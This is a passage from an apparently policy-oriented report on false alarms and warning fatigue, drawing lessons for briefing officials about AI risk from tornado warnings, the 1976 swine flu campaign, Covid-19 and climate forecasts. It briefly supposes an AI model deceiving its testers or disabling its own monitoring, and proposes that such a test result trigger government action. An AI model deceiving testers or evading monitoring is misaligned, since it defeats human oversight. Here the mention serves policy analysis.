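The original system is cheaper despite having five times as many false alarms. But the table's figures were calculated as if everyone leaves whenever the forecasters tell them to. If residents ignored more than about 15% of the original system's warnings and none of the stricter system's, the stricter one would be better. The choice depends on how much false alarms weaken people's response, which researchers have tried to measure.

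### Losing trust

People learn from experience how often a warning comes true. *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) reports an experiment in which false alarms led farmers to revise their beliefs about how accurate the forecasts were.

How much people should lower their trust in forecasters after false alarms depends on the probability the forecasters stated. If the valley's forecasters explain that a warning means a 16% chance of a flood, five false alarms in a row are no surprise, since the chance of that is 43%. If they say each time that a flood is 90% likely, the chance of five false alarms in a row is 1 in 100,000, and residents should stop believing them.

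The best field evidence comes from tornadoes, because about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different false alarm ratios from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more, other things being equal. Unlike surveys, casualty figures don't depend on people's accounts of how they responded. But the places with the most false alarms may also be dangerous in ways the analysis missed. For instance, storms that are hard to forecast may also be hard for residents to see coming.

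Surveys have produced conflicting results. One found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to respond to warnings, although they had little idea how common false alarms were where they lived. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) later found no such link in the southeastern United States, where neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. The study draws on four surveys with 4,162 respondents, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the result. But respondents reported their own behaviour and may have remembered themselves as more careful than they were.

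A laboratory experiment avoids both problems, though its participants face no danger. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), students used an overnight temperature forecast and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but a freeze on untreated roads brought a large penalty. Students whose computer gave more false alarms trusted it less and followed its advice less often. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes the effect as moderate and reports 354 participants. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. When students also saw the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

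In a similar experimental game, flat instructions to act were especially vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because they implied more certainty than was warranted. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining the reasoning without giving the probability didn't seem to work as a substitute.

False alarms probably reduce trust somewhat, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than many forecasters fear. It would be a mistake to hold back a well-founded warning because an earlier one came to nothing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how American forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover because they had raised their threshold for issuing a warning. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit.

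### Getting used to the sound

The term "alarm fatigue" comes from hospitals, where monitors beep all day because of loose sensors and harmless changes in heart rate. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned that between 85% and 99% of alarm signals needed no action from staff. Nurses who hear hundreds of these alarms a day can stop noticing them.

Psychologists call the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus habituation. It can happen without any loss of trust, as when a nurse knows that a monitor works but stops noticing its alarms. Even accurate alarms can cause habituation if they are frequent and rarely call for action. Changing the alarm's sound may regain attention for a while, but it would not restore trust in a monitor that is usually wrong.

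Tornado warnings are much rarer than hospital alarms, which may be why the number of warnings made no difference in the southeastern surveys. The frequency of AI warnings to officials probably falls somewhere in between. A legislative office may get several letters a month about AI, most of them general appeals for concern and few with anything the office can act on. A briefer can avoid adding to the problem by keeping urgent formats, such as a call to the minister's private office, for news that bears on a decision.

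### Competing for attention

An official can also notice a warning, believe it and still do nothing because something else takes priority. One explanation is the "finite pool of worry", the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one threat means less about others.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test this idea by suddenly giving almost everyone a new worry. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) found that as concern about the virus grew, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but did not worry about them less. Concern about climate change also declined little among 1,858 UK residents surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and they considered it a bigger threat than the virus. People did post less about climate change on Twitter when COVID-19 cases and deaths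 were higher. Some researchers took this as support for a finite pool of worry, but people can stop tweeting about a danger and still worry about it. Together, the results suggest that attention is much more limited than worry.

People can think a catastrophe is likely without treating it as a political priority, as American opinion about AI shows. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, only about 2% did both. This means that about 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These shares are rough because of rounding,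 but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made little difference to whether voters treated it as a priority.

But "don't care" is too strong. Voters could choose only two issues, so someone worried about rent and a sick parent may care a great deal about extinction and still put it third. The huge gap between the public's answers in percentages and in odds suggests that some respondents may also have agreed that extinction was "likely" without much thought. The poll doesn't show that voters were tired of warnings either, because a single poll can't show a decline. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and the commentator Kobe Yank-Jacobs thought the danger would stay theoretical until people saw AI affecting their own lives. Opinion could then change quickly, but Yank-Jacobs feared that this would take a crisis.

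More frightening language is unlikely to help when an official already believes the warning but has no time to deal with it. A deadline for a decision, or an option that a civil servant has already worked out, may help more.

### Were earlier AI warnings false alarms?

Sceptics sometimes argue that people have warned about AI for years and nothing has happened. Whether that is fair depends on what people warned would happen. A false alarm, as defined here, is a warning of an event that does not happen, unless action prevented it.

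OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019). It withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". Its worries included fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). OpenAI released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

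The evidence about GPT-2's risks was mixed when OpenAI released the full model. In a Cornell University survey, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

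According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many AI researchers had dismissed the delay as a bid for publicity, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed it. EFF, a digital rights group, objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up, but did not say whether withholding the model was right. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned the "fanfare".

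OpenAI had good reason to be cautious, but its warning about GPT-2 can reasonably be called a false alarm. Delaying the release probably didn't prevent much misuse, because several outside researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part. The likelier reason for the lack of misuse is that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable, and later models have become good enough for all the uses it feared. The warning had little downside, since it only delayed the full release of a research model by nine months. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended it as practice for handling more dangerous systems.

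In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who later led the *International AI Safety Report*. The laboratories carried on, Musk announced his own AI company less than four months later, and no government imposed a moratorium.

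No catastrophe followed, but the letter hadn't predicted one by any date. Six months was the length of the pause it requested, though a reader could easily mistake that for the time left before a catastrophe. A few quiet years are also weak evidence about a danger that might take decades to appear. Suppose an official in 2023 thought it equally likely that the risk of catastrophe was 1% a year or almost nothing. After three and a half years without a catastrophe, the official should lower the probability that the 1% figure is right from 50% to 49%. So "false alarm" is the wrong term. The fairer criticisms are that the letter failed to get what it asked for, and that what one famous signatory did next was hard to reconcile with its request.

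Dated forecasts are easier to judge. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described how AI might automate its own development during 2027 and become superhuman. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030. The date in the title was only the single most likely year. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still expect the event to come later. Most of the forecasters did expect it later. One of them, Scott Alexander, described the scenario as closer to a fast case than a typical one when he launched it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

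News coverage soon lost that detail. When the forecasters published longer timelines around the end of 2025, newspapers reported that the end of the world had been delayed, as in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that several of these articles had made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the midpoint of a new one.

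The forecasts have since moved the other way. The table shows the date by which two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought there was a 50% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

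The April 2026 figures reflect a shift of about a year and a half in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that such AI would arrive before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). All the forecasters also expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate of how much faster progress at Anthropic had become.

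Forecasts should change when the evidence does, even though repeated revisions can make forecasters look like preachers moving the date of the apocalypse. The direction of the revisions is a useful check, because if a group's dates always slip later, an official can predict the next delay and should adjust for it now. The AI 2027 group's dates slipped for most of a year and then came forward. Grading their own group's work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

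Some officials rejected the warnings before the forecasts could be tested. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), one of his four reasons was that these narratives had assumed a single leading model would suddenly race ahead, while several companies were competing closely. That was a fair point about one version of the argument, and Sacks added that the situation could change. But the most likely year in *AI 2027* was still 16 months away, so it was too early to declare that forecast wrong.

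The record since then favours the people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies had expected too much, by a small margin. This shows that the forecasters were not exaggerating AI's abilities, but it can't show that powerful AI will be catastrophic.

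The newest forecast could still be wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings are little evidence of whether AI will soon match experts in every other field. The forecast also assumes there won't be a substantial slowdown, so forecasters could blame one if they turn out to be wrong. They would be more believable if they said now how large a slowdown would excuse them.

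In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine, a member of the online forum LessWrong, suggests a way to check such warnings. If 2028 arrives and the situation feels much as it did in mid-2025, people focused on AI doom should stop and seriously reconsider. Valentine compares the warnings to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. Valentine admits that this test is vague. A briefer can be more exact by telling the official which results, by what date, would lower the risk estimate. Climate campaigners have had similar trouble with deadlines that passed.

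### When the warning works

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. In the 1990s, many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 the machines would read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing this "Y2K" problem. Little went seriously wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had raised a false alarm.

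The quiet New Year in 2000 did not show how large the original danger had been, because successful repairs would have left few failures either way. Engineers had set clocks forward in tests and watched unrepaired programs fail, so the fault was real. Sceptics replied that countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. But those countries often relied on software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired, and some depended less on computers. Repairs probably prevented real harm, though some organisations probably spent more than they needed to.

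When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning isn't always what prevented it. In 1976, American officials feared an influenza pandemic and began a vaccination campaign, but the campaign wasn't the reason the pandemic never came. However, a review of alleged false alarms about chemicals found that few were in fact false alarms.

The same problem will arise with AI safeguards, such as those against biological weapons. The best time to collect evidence is before the safeguards are added, when testers can record what the model does without them. Afterward, companies can count the dangerous requests the safeguards block, although many will come from curious people who would never have acted on the answers.

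### Fatigue among officials

It is unclear whether anyone has measured alarm fatigue among officials. The studies of tornadoes, icy roads and COVID-19 tested residents, students and the general public. The evidence on AI is mainly anecdotal, such as Sacks's declaration and the senior Democrat's dismissal of Coxon. Either of them might have rejected the first warning they heard, so these anecdotes don't show that repetition was the cause.

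Schiff and Schiff's experiment with state legislators could be adapted to test whether repeated warnings lose their effect. Researchers could randomly vary how many warnings each office received over a year, instead of sending every office one email, and then see who opened the next one. The pattern of responses would also help to identify the cause. Staff who had lost trust would ignore the sender whose warnings had failed but might still open messages from others. Staff who had got used to warnings would respond less even if every warning had been accurate, and might pay attention again when the format changed. If the problem was competition for attention, responses would drop during a budget crisis and recover afterwards.

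## Pandemics: acting on an uncertain warning

The 1976 influenza scare is one of the best-documented cases of a government acting on a frightening possibility. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed it from files and interviews at the request of Joseph Califano, the next administration's health secretary. Official reviews of the 2009 influenza pandemic and of Covid-19 in the UK show how governments responded to later warnings.

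### 1976: from "possible" to "will"

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, began falling ill, and one died after an overnight hike. Laboratories found swine flu in the dead man and several others. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and that people under 50 had no specific immunity to it. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. But by early March nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else.

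The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody argued for a specific estimate at the meeting. They thought antibiotics would prevent a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and few expected the virus to be very severe. The warning then changed as it moved up through government.

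| Date in March | Source | The warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Advisers' private estimates | A 2–20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 | Memo by David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) | "A strong possibility", with the death toll of 1918 among the opening facts |
| 15 | Note from Health Secretary David Mathews to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
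| 24 | President Ford's announcement | "A very real possibility" of an epidemic, of unknown seriousness |

Mathews's note merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and how deadly it would be. If an adviser put the chance of a pandemic at 2%, and the chance that such a pandemic would be as bad as 1918 at 2%, the chance of another 1918 would be 1 in 2,500. If both estimates were 20%, it would be 1 in 25.

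Mathews had asked for the probability and was told it was "unknown". He took this to mean it was at least above zero, and thought no politician could tell voters after a disaster that a 2% or 5% risk had seemed too small to spend money on. He also sent colleagues copies of a new history of the 1918 pandemic. Ford's public statement was much more careful than Mathews's note, but Ford had no number to give either. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to provide one because they considered such estimates unscientific.

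### One decision instead of two

Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs, so the government had to order it within about two weeks, but it could have decided later whether to vaccinate everyone. Sencer's memo combined manufacture, planning, vaccination and monitoring into a single "go or no go" choice. In a bundled decision like this, officials can't approve the urgent step without also accepting one that could wait.

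Sencer's staff had a reason for combining the decisions to make the vaccine and to give it. The vaccine took two weeks to produce immunity, and in that time flu could spread through a city and reach others by plane. One of Sencer's colleagues also warned that it would look bad if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. At the White House, the deputy budget director saw no point in making a busy president decide twice. Another participant called the memo "a gun to our head" because it would leak if Ford rejected it.

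One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to wait for more evidence before vaccinating. A *New York Times* reporter at the 10 March meeting recalled him asking at what point the government would switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine. Nobody answered. Alexander was asking for a stop rule, an advance agreement on what evidence would make the government pause or change course.

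Ford did not invite Alexander to the meeting of experts at the White House on 24 March. Ford asked the group for objections, heard none, and offered to listen to doubts in private. One expert later regretted staying silent. Meanwhile, people inside the CDC were telling CBS News that the evidence didn't justify vaccinating the whole country.

The campaign began on 1 October and vaccinated more than 40 million civilians in eleven weeks. During that time, one person caught swine flu without a direct link to pigs. When three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections, nine states suspended vaccination. The CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some would die soon after even a harmless injection. Officials had anticipated such deaths but had not prepared the public for them, partly because they feared discouraging people from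 getting vaccinated.

A real side effect ended the campaign on 16 December, when officials suspended vaccination after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) counted 1,098 cases between October and January, 532 of them in people who had recently had the vaccine. Some of the 532 would have fallen ill anyway. The study estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies about 400 in total. According to History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons*, more than 30 people died.

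### Was it an overreaction?

The political scientist Moshe Maor has developed a theory of disproportionate policy. *Policy overreaction* (Maor, 2012) examines policies that do "too much", act "too soon", or both, at excessive cost to society. His *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis* defines overreactions as responses that impose costs without offsetting benefits. An underreaction does some good, but less than another response would have.

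We should judge a precaution by what officials knew when they took it. If we counted only the benefits that followed, every unused fire extinguisher would be an overreaction. Judged by what officials knew in 1976, the decision to make the swine flu vaccine and the decision to use it deserve different verdicts.

Ordering the vaccine was a reasonable response to the warning. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 5%, which is within the advisers' range. Suppose also that it would have killed about 34,000 Americans, as the one that began in 1968 did, and that vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. On average, the programme would then have saved 0.05 × 34,000 × 0.5 = 850 lives. Congress provided $135 million, or about $160,000 per life saved, which was good value even at 1976 prices.

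By October the case for using the vaccine was weaker, because months of surveillance had found no second outbreak. If surveillance had an 80% chance of detecting a pandemic virus by then, the 5% chance of a pandemic should have fallen to about 1%, and the expected benefit of vaccination to 170 lives. But the government could still have vaccinated people after a second outbreak, so only the lives lost through waiting count in favour of starting early. If waiting would have lost a third of the benefit, starting in October would have saved about 60 more lives, on average, than waiting.

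But a side effect that killed one person in a million would kill 200 if the whole country was vaccinated. Nobody knew the true rate in October, but Alexander had urged caution about putting foreign material into "200 million bodies". Guillain-Barré syndrome later killed nearly one in every million people vaccinated.

The answer also depends on how severe a pandemic might have been. The table keeps the same assumptions but adds a chance that the pandemic would kill a million people, as Mathews feared.

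| Chance that a pandemic would be as bad as 1918 | Expected lives saved by not waiting | Expected deaths from the side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 200 |
| 2% | 90 | 200 |
| 20% | 380 | 200 |

Few of the advisers expected a very severe virus, so the top two rows are closer to what they believed, and starting mass vaccination in October was probably an overreaction. Someone who saw a one-in-five chance of a repeat of 1918 could reasonably disagree. Ford couldn't have done this calculation because nobody had given him separate estimates for spread and severity.

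Maor also argues that governments sometimes choose a disproportionate response on purpose. His examples include Mario Draghi's promise, as head of the European Central Bank, to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. To show that a response was deliberately disproportionate, Maor wants evidence that the policymakers saw it that way. The 1976 campaign doesn't fit, because Ford thought he was being cautious.

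Sencer objected that officials had reviewed the programme in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg reply that officials had nothing to measure the programme against in the summer reviews. Ford had announced it in March without conditions, so he had no grounds for changing his mind as long as Cooper told him a pandemic was still possible. Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the vaccine but waited to start mass vaccination until a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a set size. They admit they have the benefit of hindsight, and their plan relies partly on an untested claim by sceptics that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months.

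### 2009: a pandemic that was "moderate"

Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote the 1976 study, later chaired the review of how the World Health Organization (WHO) handled H1N1, another swine flu. The WHO declared a pandemic in June 2009 because the virus was spreading widely, and its definition of a pandemic did not depend on how ill the virus made people. Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, described the severity as moderate that month and expected most patients to recover without treatment. An official who heard only the word "pandemic" could easily have imagined a flu as deadly as the one in 1918.

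By August 2010, when the WHO declared the pandemic over, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths. The count missed many people who died untested, but it was far below what governments had feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggeration. Intellectual Property Watch (2010) reported their claim that the WHO had removed severity from its guidelines in April 2009, which the WHO denied. Doshi, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the dispute had become so polarised that it was hard to learn anything from it.

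Some critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the declaration. The WHO had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret, and some of them had ties to the industry. But two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story rejected the conspiracy theory and blamed "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". They too believed that the WHO had dropped severity from its definition of a pandemic.

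Fineberg's committee cleared the WHO of overstating the threat, according to CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011). The committee also called the definition and the system of phases "needlessly complex", and criticised the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest (Associated Press, 2011). Because the WHO had set up the committee, its criticisms are more persuasive than its favourable finding. Intellectual Property Watch reported that Chan had already acknowledged wide agreement among experts that the phases needed review, especially on severity.

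The WHO could have avoided some of this by publishing the advisers' names and interests at the start. When people learn about a conflict of interest only after the danger has passed, they have good reason to question the advice, even if it was sound.

### Covid-19: the worst case and the lost month

British emergency planners use a "reasonable worst case" to estimate how many hospital beds they might need, rather than to forecast demand. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, found that the government had relied too heavily on one such scenario, an influenza pandemic. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

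The scenario also led planners to treat a large number of deaths as something to cope with. For example, Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the health service had to plan for a 2% death rate among those infected. A summary by NHS Providers (2024) says one of the main flaws was a focus on dealing with the disease's impact instead of preventing its spread. The UK therefore had no testing and contact tracing system that it could expand quickly.

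In early 2020 ministers misread the worst case in another way. Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, told the inquiry that the government had concentrated too much on how likely it was. Even a modest probability would have justified expanding testing and drafting plans for restrictions, neither of which required anyone to stay at home. In the worst case, up to 80% of the population would be infected. If 1% of them died, the UK toll would be over 500,000, so even a 10% chance of the worst case would mean over 50,000 expected deaths.

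Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, calls February 2020 "a lost month". The government announced restrictions on 16 March and a lockdown on 23 March. Hallett accepts evidence that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. This is an estimate of something that didn't happen, and people might have behaved differently if the order had come earlier. Hallett also thinks that earlier, milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

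Lack of information explains only part of the delay. Governments were slow again in the autumn, although scientists had predicted a second wave and data and testing had improved. Hallett calls this "inexcusable".

The US government acted within two weeks in 1976 on a probability described as "unknown", while uncertainty delayed action in Britain in 2020. One likely reason is that Sencer gave Ford a deadline and a costed plan. British ministers had no worked-out plan for a lockdown, which was also far more costly and disruptive than a vaccine order. Two cases can't establish this, but they suggest that an affordable first step matters as much as a good estimate.

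In a passage from the first report, quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2024), Hallett accepts that there are proper limits to preparedness and that the cost of a false alarm may be out of proportion to the burden of an actual epidemic.

### When everyone seems to agree

Hallett found that ministers before the pandemic heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge the advice enough. Advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, and "groupthink" often weakened their advice. Dunton (2024) notes in *Covid Inquiry* that the inquiry held civil servants, experts and ministers all responsible for these failures.

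During the pandemic, ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science". Hallett praises the main scientific advisory group, SAGE, for high-quality advice, but says the slogan gave the false impression that the advice alone determined decisions. Some of the scientists received threats as a result. The slogan also concealed a political choice. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a school closure prevents, but ministers have to judge how much lost schooling that is worth.

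In 1976 Ford tried to find dissent and failed. The experts thought the meeting was staged, and many had their own reasons for supporting the plan. Several wanted to show the country what preventive medicine could do. Jonas Salk, who developed the first polio vaccine, saw a chance to close what he called the "immunity gap". Neustadt and Fineberg blame "seven or eight personal agendas" that happened to coincide. These agendas did not require dishonesty or financial gain, so a declaration of financial interests would not have revealed them.

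A show of hands is a poor way to find out what experts think. An official could instead collect written estimates and reasons before the meeting, then ask the experts with the highest and lowest estimates to explain them. In 1976, this would have revealed that estimates ranged from 2% to 20%.

### How AI differs

Influenza experts in 1976 disagreed about what the virus would do, but they could identify it in a laboratory and knew how flu kills. AI experts have no similar agreement about what the threat is or how to recognize it. If a model deceives its testers, one researcher may see an early case of loss of control while another sees only an artificial test. This disagreement makes it harder to define an AI equivalent of a second outbreak.

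There is also no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they occur. Influenza experts had only a short record, and it misled them. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading virologist, noticed that worldwide epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and warned in the *New York Times* that the next was due around 1979. With AI, a detailed scenario could take the place of the missing record, as the 1918 pandemic did for Mathews. Hallett's inquiry recommends planning for a range of scenarios. A briefing on AI could do the same by covering misuse, loss of control and gradual erosion separately, along with a future in which none of them happens.

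The hardest difference to deal with is that AI developers hold the data. A New Jersey health official sent samples from Fort Dix to the CDC, whose scientists examined the virus themselves. An AI company owns the model, runs many of the tests and can often decide what outsiders see. If a government sets a trigger for action but has no right to the test results, it may never learn that a model has reached that trigger.

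A sensible first step is to secure the government's access to test results. A minister could do this, pay for independent testers and draft an emergency order this year without deciding whether to block any model. The minister could use the order if, say, two separate teams found that a model could disable its own monitoring in realistic conditions. The order should set a review date and state which results would lead the government to withdraw it.

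Waiting for a trigger is riskier with AI than with flu. A second outbreak in 1976 would probably have left time to vaccinate many people, but a serious loss of control might leave no time to respond. The trigger for AI should therefore be a test result that comes well before any harm, even though this will mean more false alarms. It would help if a sceptic and a worried expert agreed on the trigger in advance, because neither could then easily dismiss the result.

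## Climate change: decades of warnings to governments

An influenza scare usually ends within a year or two, but scientists have been warning governments about climate change for decades. That is long enough to check the early forecasts and trace how the warnings changed as others repeated them.

### Hansen's testimony

James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified to a US Senate committee on 23 June 1988, during a drought and heat wave. He made three claims with different levels of confidence in his testimony, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988). He was 99% confident that the warming of the previous 30 years was a real trend, because chance would produce that much warming only about 1% of the time. He had "a high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was the cause. He also thought the greenhouse effect was making heat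 waves and droughts more likely in parts of the United States, but said that nobody could blame a specific drought on it.

Reporters soon applied the 99% to the wrong claims. The original Associated Press story from 1988 (republished as Associated Press, 2018) gave a 1% chance that Hansen was wrong about the cause of the warming, though it correctly reported that he didn't blame the drought on the warming. Twenty years later, Craig (2008) described Hansen in Columbia University's magazine as 99% certain that pollution was already causing droughts and heat waves.

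A 1% chance that natural variation would produce the warming is not a 1% chance that it did. Suppose a senator had thought there was a 10% chance that greenhouse warming had begun, and that if it had, there was a 50% chance of seeing a rise this large (both figures are invented). After the testimony, the chance that the warming was natural would be

(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 15%

A senator who started at 50% would end up at 2%. Both should have taken the evidence very seriously, but neither should have reached 1%.

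Craig reports that within weeks of the testimony, several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide. Almost four decades later, Congress still hasn't set an overall limit on carbon dioxide emissions.

### How the projections held up

Hansen's team projected future warming under three scenarios for greenhouse gases. RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018) compares those projections with the warming that followed.

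| Scenario | Assumption | Warming per decade, 1984–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fast growth in greenhouse gases | 0.33°C |
| B | Slower growth | 0.28°C |
| C | Drastic cuts, with no net growth after 2000 | 0.16°C |
| Observed | | 0.19–0.21°C |

Hansen's team considered Scenario B the most plausible. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, found that it overestimated warming since 1988 by about 54%. Much of the error came from the team's assumptions about human activity, because methane and the industrial gases known as CFCs grew more slowly than expected. RealClimate estimates that with the right quantities of gases, B would have projected warming of 0.20–0.22°C per decade, very close to the observed rate.

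Part of this "error" came from successful policy. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs. Governments wanted to protect the ozone layer, but CFCs also trap heat, so the treaty prevented some of the warming Hansen had projected. That part of the forecast is not a false alarm under the definition used here.

These assessments are not fully independent, since Gavin Schmidt of Hansen's old institute worked on both. But Hausfather and colleagues published their code and also checked other teams' work. Of 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, ten matched the observed warming, and 14 matched it after correction for the actual growth in greenhouse gases and other human influences.

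Critics have judged Hansen mainly by scenario A. According to RealClimate, the climate sceptic Pat Michaels told Congress that the predictions were wrong by 300%, using a graph from which he had erased the two lower scenarios. That was misleading, but Hansen had made such criticism easier by describing A to the senators as "business as usual", which they could reasonably have taken to mean the future he expected.

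### Approval line by line

The IPCC, founded in the year of Hansen's testimony, involves governments in writing the summaries of its climate reports. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes the process. Scientists finish a report that may run to thousands of pages and draft a short summary for policymakers. Governments send thousands of comments, and the scientists revise the draft. Delegates then meet the scientists and go through the new draft line by line until everyone agrees, often working through the night.

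*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out that the scientists can veto changes that misstate the evidence. Governments don't negotiate the long chapters this way. According to an IPCC (2024) factsheet, they only "accept" the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced. Apart from minor edits, the scientists may then change a chapter only to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list the changes in writing. A sentence that diplomats negotiated can therefore lead to a change in the chapter it summarizes.

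The main benefit of government approval is that it gives governments ownership of the assessment. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that it makes them active participants. A minister whose own delegation agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to call that sentence alarmist. But ownership has limits. When governments adopted the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, the United States refused to endorse the findings (Bose and Raman, 2018, *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting*).

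The drawback is less pointed wording, since any government can hold up a sentence it dislikes. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, which draws on the only media outlet allowed to watch the 2023 session, reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the message.

IPCC reports often focus on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because people can agree on those. An unlikely catastrophe that experts can't quantify is much harder to get into a consensus text, even when it is what a minister most needs to plan for.

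### Erring on the side of least drama

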